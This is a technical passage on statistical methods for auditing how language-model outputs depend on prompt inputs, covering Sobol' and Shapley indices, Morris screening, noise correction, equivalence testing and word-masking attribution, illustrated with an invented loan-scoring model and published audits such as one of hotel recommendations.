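If the total index is large and the signed effect is close to zero, the auditor should compute the signed effect separately at each level of the other factors. The auditor can instead average the absolute values of the changes, which gives 16 for identity. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) describes the same correction to Morris's method, which originally averaged the signed changes.

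### Rare but severe effects

Averages of squares can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose identity affects a model's score in only one application in a thousand, where group A gets 100 and group B gets 0. Each group is then 50 points from the midpoint, so identity contributes $50^2/1{,}000 = 2.5$ squared points. If the rest of the variance is 500, the total index is 0.005. A steady gap of about 3 points for every applicant would give the same index, though few lenders would consider the two models equally fair.

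One family of alternatives compares whole distributions of scores. The *delta index*, as Sadeghi and Matwin define it, is half the area between the score's distribution curve with one factor fixed and its curve with nothing fixed, averaged over the factor's levels. It runs from 0 to 1. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it as long as the order of the scores stays the same, so the auditor gets the same value from probabilities as from log-odds. To compute the *Cramér–von Mises index*, which Bénesse and colleagues use, the auditor finds the first-order index of whether the score falls below a given threshold, then takes a weighted average over all possible thresholds.

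These indices can detect a factor that spreads out the scores without changing their mean. But both can still miss effects that cancel out. Groups A and B have the same eight scores in the loan model, so both indices are zero for identity. Bénesse and colleagues also define a version of the Cramér–von Mises index that holds all the other factors fixed, as the total index does. This version is 0.38 for identity. Distribution-based indices also don't help much with the one-in-a-thousand case, because changing so few scores hardly changes the distribution.

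To study severe effects, it is better to transform the score before computing the ordinary indices. Owen suggests replacing it with its fourth power, or with 1 if it passes some threshold and 0 otherwise, but warns that such transformations can create new interactions. He also describes indices built from third and fourth powers and applies them to a formula for the cycle time of a piston. Surface area and initial gas volume account for most of the variance, but area matters most for the extreme high values and volume for the extreme low ones. An auditor with minimal pairs can simply list the largest changes.

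### Correlated factors and Shapley effects

All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. An auditor can ensure this when writing the prompts, but not when using real files. If two inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the variance of $\beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ is $\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + 2\rho\beta_1\beta_2$, and the last term can't be attributed to either input alone. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that when inputs are correlated, the decomposition into main effects and interactions is no longer unique, so an index can't be read as a percentage of the variance.

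The loan model shows the problem in the earlier case where three quarters of group A's applications are strong but only one quarter of group B's are. The variance is still 500, and the 20-point gap between the groups' averages gives identity a first-order index of 0.20, even though the gap comes entirely from the difference in quality. Identity's total index falls to 0.096 because an application's quality now partly predicts the applicant's group. The first-order index is therefore larger than the total index, which also includes interactions, and this is impossible when the factors are independent.

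This problem arises in real audits. Cyberey and colleagues used loan profiles in which some variables, such as age and housing, are weakly to moderately correlated, and they warn that the indices may be inaccurate for such variables. The five largest first-order indices add up to 1.05 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.12 for Ministral-8B and 1.15 for a version of Llama 3 adapted to finance. First-order indices can't add up to more than 1 when the inputs are independent, so correlation, estimation error or both must have inflated these figures.

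*Shapley effects* always add up to the whole variance. They come from a rule in economics for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In Owen's example, A, B and C would each earn 4 million francs alone. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. The shares are 4.5 million for A, 5 million for B and 5.5 million for C.

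For an audit, the members are the factors, and the earnings of a set $u$ are the variance it explains, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u])$. The Shapley effect of factor $i$ among $d$ factors is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{u \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1} \Big( \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_{u \cup \{i\}}]) - \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u]) \Big),$$

where $u$ runs over every set without factor $i$ and $|u|$ is its size. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives a share. (Explanations of a single prompt use the same rule with different earnings.) Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that these shares are never negative, whereas an earlier way of extending the decomposition to correlated inputs can give negative importance to an input that the function uses. An input that the function ignores, with an importance of zero, would then rank higher.

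With independent factors, the rule divides each interaction equally among its members, so identity and format get 0.064 each. A Shapley effect then always lies between the first-order index and the total index. These are the three measures before and after the correlation between quality and identity:

| Factor | First-order, independent | Total, independent | Shapley, independent | First-order, correlated | Total, correlated | Shapley, correlated |
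|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.705 |
| Opinion | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.153 |
| Format | 0 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Sum | 0.872 | 1.128 | 1 | 1.072 | 0.896 | 1 |

The last column adds up correctly, but identity's share has more than doubled with no change in the model. Part of that share comes from the model's legitimate response to quality. Owen and Prieur give a more extreme example, a function that simply returns its first input. A second input that has correlation $\rho$ with the first has a Shapley effect of $\rho^2/2$ of the variance, although the function never uses it. This is a serious drawback for an audit, because a positive Shapley effect for race in real files doesn't show that the model responds to race.

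Shapley effects also give no information about interactions, as Rabitti and Borgonovo observe in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. A share of 0.064 could be a main effect or half of an interaction twice that size. Computing the effects requires the variance explained by every set of factors, and ten factors have more than a thousand sets. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* argues that this computation is worthwhile when inputs are dependent, because first-order and total indices can then mislead even when used together. It proposes a random-sampling algorithm to reduce the computation.

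Bénesse and colleagues instead compute four indices for each input. One first-order index and one total index include influence through correlated inputs, and a second pair excludes it. They applied a similar comparison, based on the Cramér–von Mises index, to a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Much of the influence of sex passed through other variables, so deleting sex from the data would not be enough to make the predictions fair. An auditor who wants to know whether the model itself responds to sex needs the indices that exclude influence through correlated inputs.

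Even those fail if the correlation is perfect. If every application from group A were strong and every one from group B weak, quality would reveal the group, and identity's total index would be zero even if changing the group alone moved every score by 16 points. No reanalysis could recover this effect, because the data would contain no weak applications from group A or strong ones from group B, so the auditor would have to write prompts with those combinations.

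### Changing the input distribution

The indices also depend on how much weight the auditor gives each level, and these weights are often close to guesses. Hart and Gremaud developed a way to test how much the choice of weights matters without running the model again. They reweight the results already collected and search, within limits, for the weights that change the indices most.

One test used the function $1.5X_1 + 1.25X_2 + X_3$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The original total indices were 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. One reweighting lowered all three but left their relative importance unchanged, while another lowered the first and raised the other two. A second test used the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain inputs. Reweighting could change the size and order of the two largest indices, but one index that was near zero stayed near zero.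 This suggests that a finding of almost no influence is more reliable than a ranking of the leading factors, though two small mathematical examples are weak evidence about language models.

The check can be too weak if it tries only very small changes to the distribution. In a second version of the Lorenz test, this made the indices look robust at first.

The loan model shows a similar pattern when the mix of formats changes. If three quarters of applications are tables, identity's first-order index rises from 0 to 0.032, and if all of them are tables, it reaches 0.128. Its total index stays at 0.128 throughout. But the total index does depend on the sizes of the groups. If group B makes up 10% of applicants instead of half, with the formats evenly split, identity's total index drops to 0.046 and the unnormalised effect drops from 64 squared points to 23, although the gap in each minimal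 pair is still 16 points. Weighting an audit by the real population can therefore make discrimination look smaller because the group it harms is small, so the auditor should weight groups equally when measuring how the model treats them.

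## Estimating the dependence from a limited number of model calls

The indices are averages over every combination of levels, so an exact calculation needs at least one model call for each combination. Four factors with two levels each need 16 calls, but twenty such factors need more than a million. An auditor who can't make that many calls has to estimate the averages from a sample of prompts. The main designs differ in which prompts the auditor runs and in how much the auditor can learn about interactions.

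### Running every combination

If the number of combinations is manageable, the auditor should run them all. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this for the question "3+2=". Each prompt had one of seven instructions (such as "Pretend you're a math expert.") or none, then any subset of ten worked examples, five correct and five incorrect, and then the question. That makes $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ prompts, which they ran on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The score was the probability that the model's answer would begin with "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt contained only the question. They read this probability directly instead of sampling an answer, so one call per prompt was enough.

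With a full grid, the auditor can compute both indices from simple averages and variances of the scores. For example, the auditor calculates a factor's total index from the average variance of the scores within groups of prompts that differ only in that factor.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proves that these calculations give the Sobol' indices exactly. The paper addresses a related problem, in which a researcher repeats a data analysis under every reasonable combination of choices to see how much the conclusion depends on them. Its method, DECIDE, can also use other measures of spread and other summaries. For example, an auditor can take the range within each group and report the largest one, which is the most that a factor changes the score anywhere on the grid. This would catch rare but severe effects that an average hides.

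Researchers often fit a regression to the grid instead and read each factor's importance from the coefficients. Rewolinski and colleagues use an invented example of three two-way choices to show how this can fail. The first two choices act only through their interaction, and switching either one changes the accuracy of the analysis by 5 percentage points. Switching the third always changes it by 4 points. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two choices no importance. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent interactions, also ranked the third choice first under their usual settings. The direct calculation ranks the choices correctly, and there is little reason to approximate a function whose values are all known.

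A regression can still be a useful summary. Lauziere and colleagues first fitted one with a separate effect for each instruction and each example, and it explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. On a balanced full grid, this percentage is the sum of the first-order indices, so interactions must account for roughly the remaining quarter. The regression for GPT-OSS-20B clearly misfits the prompt with no instructions or examples, predicting a score of 3.3 when the score is 1 by definition.

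Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the explained share to 85% and 80%. Incorrect examples often did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. In a regression that kept only clearly supported terms, the interaction between two incorrect examples was positive for 11 of 14 pairs in Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 in GPT-OSS-20B. But these regressions left out interactions between instructions and examples, although two of the instructions had by far the largest separate effects on GPT-OSS-20B. Total indices computed directly from the same 8,192 scores would have included these interactions without any more model calls.

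Some grids have gaps because certain combinations are impossible. Rewolinski and colleagues merge two factors if one completely determines the other. If a factor applies only in some prompts, such as a co-applicant's name, they compute its importance over those prompts alone and report those prompts' share of the grid. They fill other gaps with the closest matching results, which makes the variance decomposition approximate.

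### The two-matrix method

When the grid is too large to run, an auditor can estimate both indices from random prompts. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the standard procedure, which for $k$ factors works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ prompts at random from the input distribution and write their levels in a table $A$, with one row per prompt and one column per factor. Draw another $N$ prompts independently and write them in a table $B$.
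2. For each factor $i$, copy $A$ and replace column $i$ with the same column from $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model on every row of $A$, $B$ and the $k$ mixed tables.

This takes $N(k+2)$ model calls. Each row of $A$ has a partner in $A_B^{(i)}$ that can differ from it only in factor $i$. Jansen's formula for the total index uses the squared difference between their scores:

$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{1}{2N\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)} \sum_{v=1}^{N} \big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2.$$

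The estimate divides by 2 because two independent draws from the same distribution have an expected squared difference of twice its variance. In the loan model, the new identity differs from the old one half the time, and the scores then differ by 16. The average squared difference is $16^2/2 = 128$, and half of that is 64.

The first-order index $S_i$ comes from comparing the outputs for $B$ and $A_B^{(i)}$. Matching rows share factor $i$ and have independent values for everything else, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that remains once factor $i$ is fixed. Dividing this by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives $S_i$. An auditor who wants only total indices can skip running the model on $B$, which saves $N$ calls.

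Jansen's formula is a reasonable default for estimating the total index. Puy and colleagues compared eight formulas, including Jansen's, on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and budgets of 10 to 1,000 runs, varying the sampling method and the input distribution. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for approximating the true indices. This is only indirect evidence about prompts, because the test functions had continuous inputs and no random noise.

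In the loan model, using 1,000 rows would estimate identity's total index with a standard error of about 0.004. This would take 6,000 calls, while the full grid needs only 16, so the method makes sense only for much larger grids. With twenty two-level factors, 1,000 rows would take 22,000 calls, while the full grid would need about a million.

The method also wastes calls on factors with few levels. If a factor has two equally likely levels, half of the mixed prompts are identical to their partners and provide no information about it. The auditor can instead switch the level every time and divide the mean squared difference by 4 rather than 2. For identity this gives $256/4 = 64$, as before, but the same number of informative comparisons requires half as many mixed prompts.

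### Morris screening

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know which factors are worth studying further. The auditor can find these with few model calls by using Morris's method, which averages each factor's *elementary effects*. An elementary effect is the change in the score when one factor changes and the others stay fixed at a randomly chosen setting.

The auditor starts from a random prompt and changes one factor at a time, keeping each earlier change, until every factor has changed once. This sequence of prompts is called a *trajectory*. With $k$ factors, it takes $k+1$ calls and gives one elementary effect for each factor, so $r$ trajectories take $r(k+1)$ calls. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) varied seven inputs to a simulator of human physiology along 20 trajectories, which took $20 \times 8 = 160$ runs.

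With two-level factors, the auditor should always subtract in the same direction, such as group A minus group B, whichever way the trajectory moved. Three summaries of the elementary effects are useful: the mean, the mean absolute value and the standard deviation. With enough trajectories, the loan model would give these values:

| Factor | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation |
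|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Opinion | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Identity | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Format | 0 | 16 | 16 |

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes Morris's suggestion to plot the mean against the standard deviation. A factor near zero on both is probably negligible. A large mean with no spread indicates an effect that adds to the others. If a two-level factor has a large spread and the score isn't random, the factor must interact with at least one other factor, though the plot doesn't show which. For factors with more than two unordered levels, such as four racial groups, a single signed mean makes no sense, so the auditor should summarise each pair of levels separately.

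The method needs few model calls because $r$ is small, but a small $r$ also makes it unreliable for detecting effects that depend on unusual settings. If a name matters in only one setting in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten independent elementary effects will all miss it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes Morris's method as a common first step before a more computationally demanding analysis, and mentions a variant that collects extra elementary effects for the inputs that look unimportant. This variant is a sensible use of extra calls in an audit, where wrongly dismissing a factor is usually worse than wrongly flagging one.

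Any design that compares pairs needs a careful way to handle failed answers. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* discards an elementary effect if either of its two runs was flagged. An auditor who did the same with refusals could hide a bias, since a model might refuse more often for one group. It is safer to analyse refusals as a second score.

### Randomising every factor and fitting a regression

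In the fourth design, the auditor draws every factor's level at random for each call and doesn't match the prompts. The auditor estimates the average signed effect of the applicant's group by subtracting the mean score of the group B prompts from the mean score of the group A prompts. The other factors vary too, but they are independent of the group and balance out on average. The auditor can then divide the same calls by format, opinion, or any other factor, so each call contributes to every estimate.

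Suppose the score is a yes/no decision and the auditor makes 10,000 calls, 5,000 at each level of a factor. The variance of a yes/no score is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the answers are yes. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{5{,}000} + \frac{0.25}{5{,}000}} = 0.01,$$

or one percentage point. This limit is the same whether the audit has two factors or fifty. If the auditor instead divided the 10,000 calls into twenty separate experiments, one for each factor, each would have 500 calls and a standard error of up to 0.045.

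A regression of the score on all the factors gives the same kind of estimate, usually with a smaller standard error, because it removes the variation that the other factors explain. It finds interactions only if the auditor includes terms for them. In the loan model, a regression with only separate effects would estimate identity's effect as about zero, and adding the product of identity and format would recover the 8 points exactly. Interactions are also harder to estimate. With 10,000 yes/no answers, the standard error for the difference between a name's effect in tables and its effect in paragraphs is up to 0.02, twice that of the average effect.

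Minimal pairs can still be more efficient for a single factor. If the loan model's answers have no randomness, one pair is enough to measure the officer's 12 points, since everything else cancels. An auditor with one main concern can combine the two approaches by drawing random prompts and running each twice, with only that factor switched.

The auditor can also compute Sobol' indices from the fitted regression. When two-level factors are balanced and coded ±1, each squared coefficient is that term's contribution to the variance ($20^2$, $6^2$ and $8^2$ in the loan model), and dividing it by the total variance gives the index. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) studies this approach for fitted functions in general. The approach can need far fewer runs than direct sampling, but the indices are only as accurate as the fit, and random noise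 in the output makes them converge more slowly.

If calls are very expensive, the auditor can choose the combinations deliberately. *TCARD* (2026) constructs nearly balanced designs that limit how many components appear together, and used one to screen prompt components in 21 evaluation runs. That many runs can't separate many interactions, because even seven components involve 29 unknown quantities (the average, seven separate effects and 21 pairwise interactions).

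Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used full randomisation to audit twelve models as travel assistants. In each trial, a model recommended one of five invented hotels. Each hotel had a random guest rating, number of reviews, age of the latest review, price, chain or independent status, and position in the list. Its listing could also include an eco-certification or a line saying that the management responds to reviews. The request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability, in one of nine wordings. A single hotel has 432 possible combinations of attributes, not counting its name and position, so there are about 15 trillion ways to fill the five places. The main experiment used 3,024 trials per model.

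These are some of the average effects on the chance that the models recommend a hotel, pooled across all twelve:

| Change to the hotel | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.65 | 30.94 to 32.36 |
| Price $249 instead of $129 | −30.03 | −30.75 to −29.32 |
| Eco-certification | +11.61 | 11.04 to 12.18 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.31 | 7.55 to 9.07 |
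| Listed fifth instead of first | −3.68 | −4.66 to −2.71 |
| Chain instead of independent | −1.79 | −2.42 to −1.16 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.55 | 0.94 to 2.16 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.11 | −0.51 to 0.73 |

A hotel's position in the list is the clearest example of an input that should not matter. Listing a hotel first rather than in one of the other four places had the same effect on the models' choices as cutting its price by about $12 a night, yet position appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons they gave. This pooled figure combines models that differed widely. Position had almost no effect on most of them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

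Baig and colleagues randomised so much in one experiment that they could also test interactions. A high rating had more influence when it came from many reviews, and eco-certification was worth $65 a night for the couple but $37 for the family. The effects changed little across the nine wordings of the request, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points for each effect.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

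Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can receive different scores. Some of the difference between two prompts' scores may therefore come from this randomness. Averages of signed differences are still correct on average, because the random parts tend to cancel. Squaring the differences or taking their absolute values prevents this cancellation, so the noise adds to the measured effect.

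The earlier example of a meaningless reference number on the loan application shows the size of the error. With a noise variance of 100, Jansen's formula gives the number a total index of $100/600$, or about 0.17. If the auditor runs each prompt $m$ times and averages the answers, the noise variance drops to $100/m$. With $m = 10$, the apparent index is $10/510$, or about 0.02.

| Factor | True total index | Estimate with one answer per prompt | Estimate with ten answers per prompt |
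|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.804 |
| Identity | 0.128 | 0.273 | 0.145 |
| Opinion | 0.072 | 0.227 | 0.090 |
| Reference number | 0 | 0.167 | 0.020 |

First-order indices have the opposite error. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, give the value that the usual estimate approaches as the number of prompts grows, which is

$$S_i \left[1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + mV}\right],$$

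where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance among answers to the same prompt and $V$ is the variance due to the prompts. With one answer per prompt, quality's first-order index falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Since the formula contains $m$ but not the number of prompts, running more prompts only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong value.

The error can be large for yes/no decisions. If a model approves half of the prompts with probability 0.4 and the other half with probability 0.6, differences between prompts contribute a variance of only 0.01, while the random choice between yes and no contributes 0.24. With one answer per prompt, a reference number that has no effect on the approval probability would get a total index of 0.96.

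Morris's mean absolute effect has the same problem. If the noise in the loan scores is normally distributed, the reference number appears to change the score by 11 points on average, and the officer's opinion appears to change it by 15 instead of 12. An auditor who used only this measure might study both further or dismiss both.

Repeating every prompt is the simplest remedy, but it leaves fewer calls for new prompts. Kouye and Mazo propose an algorithm that divides the budget according to how random the model is. They also point out that an index is a ratio, so its estimate can become very unstable when the variance in the denominator is close to zero. This is likely with a model that hardly responds to any of the factors, and the auditor should then report the unnormalised effects.

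Measuring the noise and subtracting it often takes fewer model calls. Half the mean squared difference between two answers to the same prompt estimates the noise variance, here 100. The auditor subtracts this from the numerator and denominator of the ratio, which for identity gives $(164-100)/(600-100) = 0.128$. Two answers per prompt are enough, so most of the budget can go to new prompts. The corrected index of an inert factor will sometimes be slightly negative by chance. The auditor should report the negative value, because replacing such values with zero would bring back a small upward bias.

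This error is much smaller in a regression, which averages the noise over all the calls. With 10,000 calls and the right terms in the regression, the reference number's coefficient in the loan model would have a standard error of 0.1. Squaring the coefficient would then add only about 0.01 squared points on average, compared with 100 for the two-matrix method with single answers. Researchers can also avoid the noise altogether by reading the model's probabilities, as Lauziere and colleagues did, if the supplier makes them available.

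Some auditors set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. This changes the system under test if the lender will use a higher setting. It made little difference in the hotel audit, where the ratio of the rating effect to the price effect was −1.07 at the usual temperature and −1.06 at zero.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

When the answers are free text, there may be no single score to average. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduced *distribution-based sensitivity analysis*, which compares sets of answers instead. The auditor replaces one word of a prompt with a similar word and collects several answers to each version. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The auditor then compares the distances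 between answers to different versions with the distances between answers to the same version. The *energy distance* does this by doubling the average distance between the two sets and subtracting the average distance within each set.

Rauba and colleagues applied the method to legal and medical prompts and found that models rarely agreed on which words mattered. In one comparison of seven models, the rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. Some of the disagreement may have been noise, because the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few samples and stabilized with more. The method also starts from a single prompt, so its result applies only near that prompt unless the auditor repeats it over the input distribution.

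The distance between two finite sets of answers is usually above zero even if changing the prompt had no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar use a permutation test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) to estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce. They pool the answers to both prompts, split them at random into two new sets, and recompute the distance. They repeat this many times, with no extra model calls, and the p-value is roughly the fraction of splits that gave a distance at least as large as the original one.

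One experiment compared GPT-4's answers to a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. The distance was 0.22 for "doctor", which was not statistically significant, and 0.32 for "comedian", which was. Without the significance test, 0.22 might look like a substantial effect. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the doctor instruction had no effect, since noise could have hidden a small one.

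Testing many factors makes false alarms likely. If twenty factors have no effect and each is tested independently at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.25% in this example. Baig and colleagues used Holm's method, a less strict alternative, for the twelve hypotheses they had fixed in advance, and ten of the results remained significant.

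### Supporting a claim of no dependence

If an audit finds no statistically significant effect, there may be no effect, or the audit may have been too small to detect it. With 100 yes/no answers, the standard error can be 10 percentage points, and the audit would then miss a 15-point bias more than half the time. Before collecting data, the auditor should work out the *detectable effect size*, commonly defined as the effect that the audit would detect 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 points for the audit with 10,000 yes/no answers.

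To claim that a factor doesn't matter, the auditor also has to define the largest effect that counts as negligible, called the *equivalence margin*. Baig and colleagues set it at 1.5 percentage points before running their main experiment. They used two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above +1.5 points and the other to reject effects below −1.5. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The line about management responses passed easily, since even its 95% interval is −0.51 to 0.73.

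The age of the latest review shows why the two questions need separate tests. Its effect of 1.55 points is clearly different from zero, but the interval from 0.94 to 2.16 contains the margin. The models do use this information, but the data don't establish whether they use it enough to matter by the study's own standard.

The result for management responses is averaged over twelve models, so opposite effects in different models could cancel. Baig and colleagues calculated in advance that the detectable effect for this factor was 1.79 points, which is consistent with the 3,024 trials run on a single model. With that precision, a model with no dependence would pass the 1.5-point test only about half the time. The audit is therefore good evidence that management responses hardly matter on average, but a hotel owner who cares about one particular assistant would need more trials.

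Narrower margins require many more calls. For a yes/no score with an approval rate near 50%, an auditor needs about 9,500 calls for an 80% chance of confirming that an inert factor's effect is within 3 percentage points, and about 38,000 for 1.5 points. The margin should depend on how the effect would change people's outcomes. For a lender with 10,000 applicants in each group, a difference of 1.5 points means 150 more approvals in one group, which many people would not call negligible.

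An equivalence test on the average signed effect can also miss effects that cancel. In the loan model, identity would pass any such test if the auditor averaged over both formats, because its effects in the two formats cancel. An auditor who claims no dependence should therefore also run separate tests at each level of the factors most likely to interact with the input being tested, or report an upper confidence limit on the noise-corrected total effect.

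A negative control in the hotel audit also failed. Baig and colleagues drew the hotels' names at random from 40 they had chosen as neutral and expected the names to have no influence, but a joint test clearly rejected this ($p < 0.001$). They consider each name's contribution small, and random assignment keeps the names from biasing the other estimates. But the joint test shows only that the names don't all affect the model in the same way. An equivalence test for each name would have shown whether any of the differences exceeded 1.5 points.

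Finally, the auditor can check the analysis with a *planted effect*, a dependence of known size added to the data. Suppose 50% of applicants are approved in an audit with 10,000 calls. Changing a random 6% of group A's refusals to approvals raises that group's approval rate by 3 points. If the auditor starts from data with no group effect and repeats this many times, choosing the refusals at random each time, the analysis should detect the planted effect about 85% of the time. A much lower rate would point to a mistake in the code or a larger standard error than the auditor assumed. The auditor should change the raw answers, so that the check also covers the step that turns text into scores. The auditor should also plant an interaction, such as 3 points in favour of group A in tables and 3 points against it in paragraphs, because an analysis that compares only averages will miss it.

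Rauba and colleagues describe a related check that alters the prompts. They made some changes that should affect a model's advice about heart disease, such as moving a patient's cholesterol into another risk category, and others that should not, such as changing the patient's name. They counted how often the test detected each kind. These rates depend on both the test and the model, so a detected name change may be a false alarm, or the model may be treating the two names differently. A planted effect avoids this ambiguity because the auditor knows what was added.

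## Measuring hundreds or thousands of inputs at once

In the loan audit, the auditor picks a few factors and writes out the levels of each. An auditor can instead take one finished prompt and treat every word or sentence in it as a factor with two levels, kept or masked. To mask a word, the auditor deletes it or replaces it with a placeholder. A prompt with $n$ such inputs has $2^n$ versions, which is 16 for four words and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

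The loan audit measures how much the score depends on identity across all the applications in the input distribution, while a masking study looks for the parts of one application that produced its score. A masking study can reveal a dependence on a word that nobody thought to test, but the result holds only for that prompt. Also, masking an applicant's name compares a named applicant with a nameless one, whereas a bias audit needs to compare group A with group B.

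### What masking does to a prompt

Removing a word can reverse the meaning of the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which changes from praise to complaint when "never" is removed.

If each word of a 100-word prompt has an even chance of staying, nearly every masked version is missing between 35 and 65 words. An index that weights all $2^n$ versions equally therefore measures how the model responds to fragments of the prompt. People rarely send a language model such fragments, and it may respond differently to complete prompts.

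The placeholder can also distort the result. Qin and colleagues replace each masked word with a special mask token and argue that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested such inputs with a detector for text unlike the model's usual input. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, the detector often flagged prompts with masked or erased words, but not prompts in which another language model had filled the gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. Its own model learned to predict masked words during training, so the mask token came to represent missing information. Models that write one token after another, including those Qin and colleagues tested, have no such training. The placeholder is therefore probably not neutral for most models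 an auditor would test.

A model may have used a word even if removing that word leaves the score unchanged. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of inferring that the word was not used. Suppose a loan application mentions the applicant's job in two places. Masking either mention alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the fact. Masking a woman's name likewise removes little information about her gender if "she" remains. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library that lets users mask related pieces, such as a name and a pronoun, as a single input.

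### Dividing a score between two words

Suppose a model rates how positive the film review is, and the auditor masks only "never" and "fails". These are invented scores for the four versions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 1 |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | −1 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | −2 |
| Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |

Starting from the version with both words masked, restoring "never" alone lowers the score by 2, and restoring "fails" alone lowers it by 3. If these effects added, the full sentence would score −4. It actually scores 3, so the two words have an interaction of 7. This is a *Harsanyi interaction*, after the economist John Harsanyi. For any set of words $S$, the formula is

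$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when the auditor keeps only the words in $T$, and $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$. To recover the score of any version, add up the interactions of all the sets whose words are all present, including the empty set. For the full sentence this gives $1 - 2 - 3 + 7 = 3$.

A *Shapley value* instead gives each word a single number. It uses the same rule as the Shapley effects for variance, but the "earnings" of a set of words are the score itself. "Never" adds −2 if the auditor restores it first and +5 if "fails" is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. "Fails" adds −3 or +4, so its value is 0.5. The two values sum to 2, the difference between the full sentence and the version with neither word. Both are positive, although each word alone lowers the score, because each gets half of the interaction.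 Kang and colleagues criticize methods that give each word one number because they assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately and don't show the double negative.

Shapley values also depend on what replaces the inputs that are left out. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes two options, a fixed reference value or a sample of real data. For a prompt, these correspond to a placeholder and text from other prompts.

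With many words, an exact Shapley value requires more versions of the prompt than anyone can run. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) estimated the influence of 100 adjectives in prompts with KernelSHAP, which runs a sample of versions and fits a weighted linear regression to their scores. The weights favour versions that keep nearly all or nearly none of the inputs. With 100 inputs, the versions that keep one input have about 25 times the combined weight of those that keep 50. An index based on masking each word with even chance puts most of its weight on versions that keep about half the words, so it can rank the words differently from Shapley values even when both are computed exactly.

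The methods for long prompts mostly use a third description, the *Fourier transform*. It codes each word as +1 if kept and −1 if masked, which gives the same kind of formula as the invented loan model. With $a$ for "never" and $b$ for "fails", the score is

$$Y = 0.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 1.75ab.$$

If all four versions are equally likely, the squared coefficients show that the interaction accounts for 83% of the variance, and the total indices are 0.98 for "never" and 0.85 for "fails". A prompt with $n$ words has $2^n$ coefficients, so the methods below must all avoid estimating most of them.

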